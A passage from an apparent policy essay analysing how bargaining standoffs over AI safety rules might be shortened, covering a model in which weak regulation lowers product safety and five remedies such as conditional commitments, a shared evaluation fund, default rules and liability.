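- Early in the standoff, groups that suffer badly from delay are still holding out. The smaller bill matters more to them, so they concede sooner. If nobody concedes, each side also learns faster that its rival is resilient.
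- Late in the standoff, only groups that can bear the delay remain. They wait for the money, and the reform comes later than it would have without aid.

A larger amount of aid strengthens whichever effect its timing has. Donors are often slow, because they have to notice the problem, argue about it and find the money. Western governments discussed aid to Russia for more than a year before they assembled a $24 billion package in 1992, and most of the money had not arrived by early 1994. Such delays may partly explain why Alesina and colleagues found that International Monetary Fund programmes had at best a weak effect on when countries reformed.

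Announcing a subsidy for AI safety testing in advance could also delay the testing. If a government promised a grant for 2028, companies would have a reason to put off hiring evaluators until then. The government could avoid this by paying at once, or by promising to reimburse companies that had already hired them.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

Sharing a burden helps only if the parties cannot pass it back to one another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supply chain in which one company develops a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist can then add more. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

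The table applies the simplest version of the model, with revenue and cost factors of 1 and an equal split of revenue.

| Rule | Safety the developer builds in | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

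In the second row, the developer spends nothing on safety because the law requires the specialist to make up the difference. The specialist still earns a small profit, so it stays in the market. The final product is less safe than it would have been without the rule. In this example, the same thing happens with any minimum between about 0.38 and 0.50, just below the safety level the companies would have reached voluntarily.

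The rule on both companies makes the product safer and raises both profits. A simple promise could not have achieved this, because once the developer had built in 0.50, the specialist would have earned most by stopping at 0.75, leaving the developer worse off than with no rule. The law lets each company rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

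The model assumes that customers pay for safety, and its two companies are partners, so it does not describe a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Regulating only one of two rivals creates a different problem, because the unregulated one can overtake it. But the model does suggest that if weak rules applied only to the hospitals and banks that use AI, frontier developers could leave more of the safety work to those customers.

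### Five remedies for frontier AI

The table lists five ways of applying these ideas to AI, with what each would cost and who could stop it.

| Remedy | How it could shorten the standoff | Main cost | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments that bind only if rivals match them | Removes the risk of slowing down alone | Slower progress if rivals do match | Any leading company that refuses to join |
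| A common fund for evaluators | Spreads the cost of testing | Fees from every company | Companies that refuse to pay, unless a law makes them |
| Antitrust guidance | Makes joint promises less risky | Companies might use it to hide collusion | The antitrust agencies |
| A default rule | Limits how long stalling can work | A crude rule might take effect | The president, or a later Congress that postpones it |
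| Liability for harm | Raises the companies' cost of delay | Lawsuits and excessive caution | The president, for a federal law; a pre-emption law, for a state one |

**Matching commitments.** In Fudenberg and Koh's example, slowing down is worth the risk only if a firm thinks its rival is at least 17% likely to follow. If the firm instead promises to slow down only when its rival signs the same promise, it avoids the worst outcome, which is slowing down alone. The promise is then worth offering even if the rival is unlikely to sign.

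A conditional offer still fails if the other parties lose nothing by refusing it. In 1992 European governments proposed a carbon tax on condition that other rich countries adopted it too. Before the 1997 Kyoto climate talks they offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others did the same. Barrett reports that the others refused both times, and that Europe dropped the tax and settled for an 8% cut.

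The ozone treaty also depended on others joining, since it took effect only after countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. But it banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. An agreement among AI companies could make refusal costly in a similar way if large customers agreed to buy only from companies that had signed. The federal government is one such customer, and the White House could adopt that purchasing rule without Congress.

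It would be harder to put pressure on China. The closest thing the United States has to the trade ban is its control over advanced chips, but it already restricts their export to China. It could only threaten to tighten those restrictions or offer to relax them, and Amodei wants to keep them in place. China can also make some chips itself, as it once made its own CFCs.

A common fund would remove the reason to wait in the earlier example. If the three parties split the cost of 6 for a rule worth 10 to each of them, every party would pay 2 and gain 8 overall, whoever goes first.

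Companies could share evaluators' salaries and computing costs through the fund, but not their losses from delayed releases or leaked secrets, which probably matter more to them. Under the Accord's December deadlines, each company hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to offend a paying client. The fund would also weaken that pressure if it collected fees from all the companies and assigned the auditors. It should pay for testing but not for repairs, given what happened with the halon plants.

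**Antitrust guidance.** The antitrust agencies could publish a list of safety agreements they would not challenge, such as agreements to share test results or adopt the same waiting period. This would cost little and need no new law. But it would not bind private plaintiffs, so consumers could still sue, as four did in September. Officials who called the companies' request "moat-digging" also seem unlikely to issue such guidance soon. It would mainly help companies that already wanted to make matching commitments, because it would not give any company a new reason to slow down.

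**A default rule.** Suppose a law splits a cost of 10 equally between two parties if they have not settled within two months. Conceding today costs a party 8, while waiting for the default costs 2 in delay plus a 5 share of the split. Both parties therefore wait, and the reform arrives after exactly two months. If the deadline is six months away, they may hold out for the first three months much as they would without one, but the delay cannot exceed six months.

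A harsh default is riskier. Suppose each party would lose 12 under it. Each would rather concede than let it take effect, but hopes the other will concede at the last moment. If they toss a coin whenever both concede, each holds out with a probability of 43%, so there is an 18% chance that neither concedes and both suffer the default. A lenient default fails because a company that prefers it to any likely agreement will stall.

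Congress could pass a law applying the Commerce Department's tests to every frontier developer if the companies' planned standards body has not agreed on its own tests by a set date. This would work only if legislators did not postpone the date. The European Union postponed its rules on high-risk AI when the standards were late. Stopping a round of military base closures was harder, because opponents had to defeat the whole list within 45 days. An AI law could similarly let Congress reject the default tests as a whole but not amend them. The president could veto such a law, but a state could pass a similar one.

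Liability could make two companies each pay 1% of the public's loss from delay. In the earlier example, the public lost 100 times as much as each party for every month of delay, so this would double each company's own loss. The expected wait and the public's expected loss would both fall by half.

Liability speeds up agreement on a safety rule only if the rule would reduce what a company expects to pay. The rule might do so by preventing accidents or by protecting companies that obey it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes that protection, and it would give companies less reason to do more than the law requires. Without it, liability speeds up agreement only if companies believe the rule will prevent accidents. No company could pay for the worst disasters, so the threat of lawsuits is weakest for those.

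Lawsuits also take years, whereas a tax makes delay expensive from the first day. In 1990 the United States taxed ozone-depleting chemicals at $1.37 a pound, adjusted for how much damage each one did, and by 1995 the rate was $5.35. DeSombre reports that the tax helped triple the price of many of these chemicals, and that some observers think it contributed more to the phase-out than the regulations did. Congress could similarly charge developers a monthly fee for each frontier model that no outside evaluator had tested. The president could veto such a fee, whereas a state could extend liability without federal approval, though Congress could later override it.
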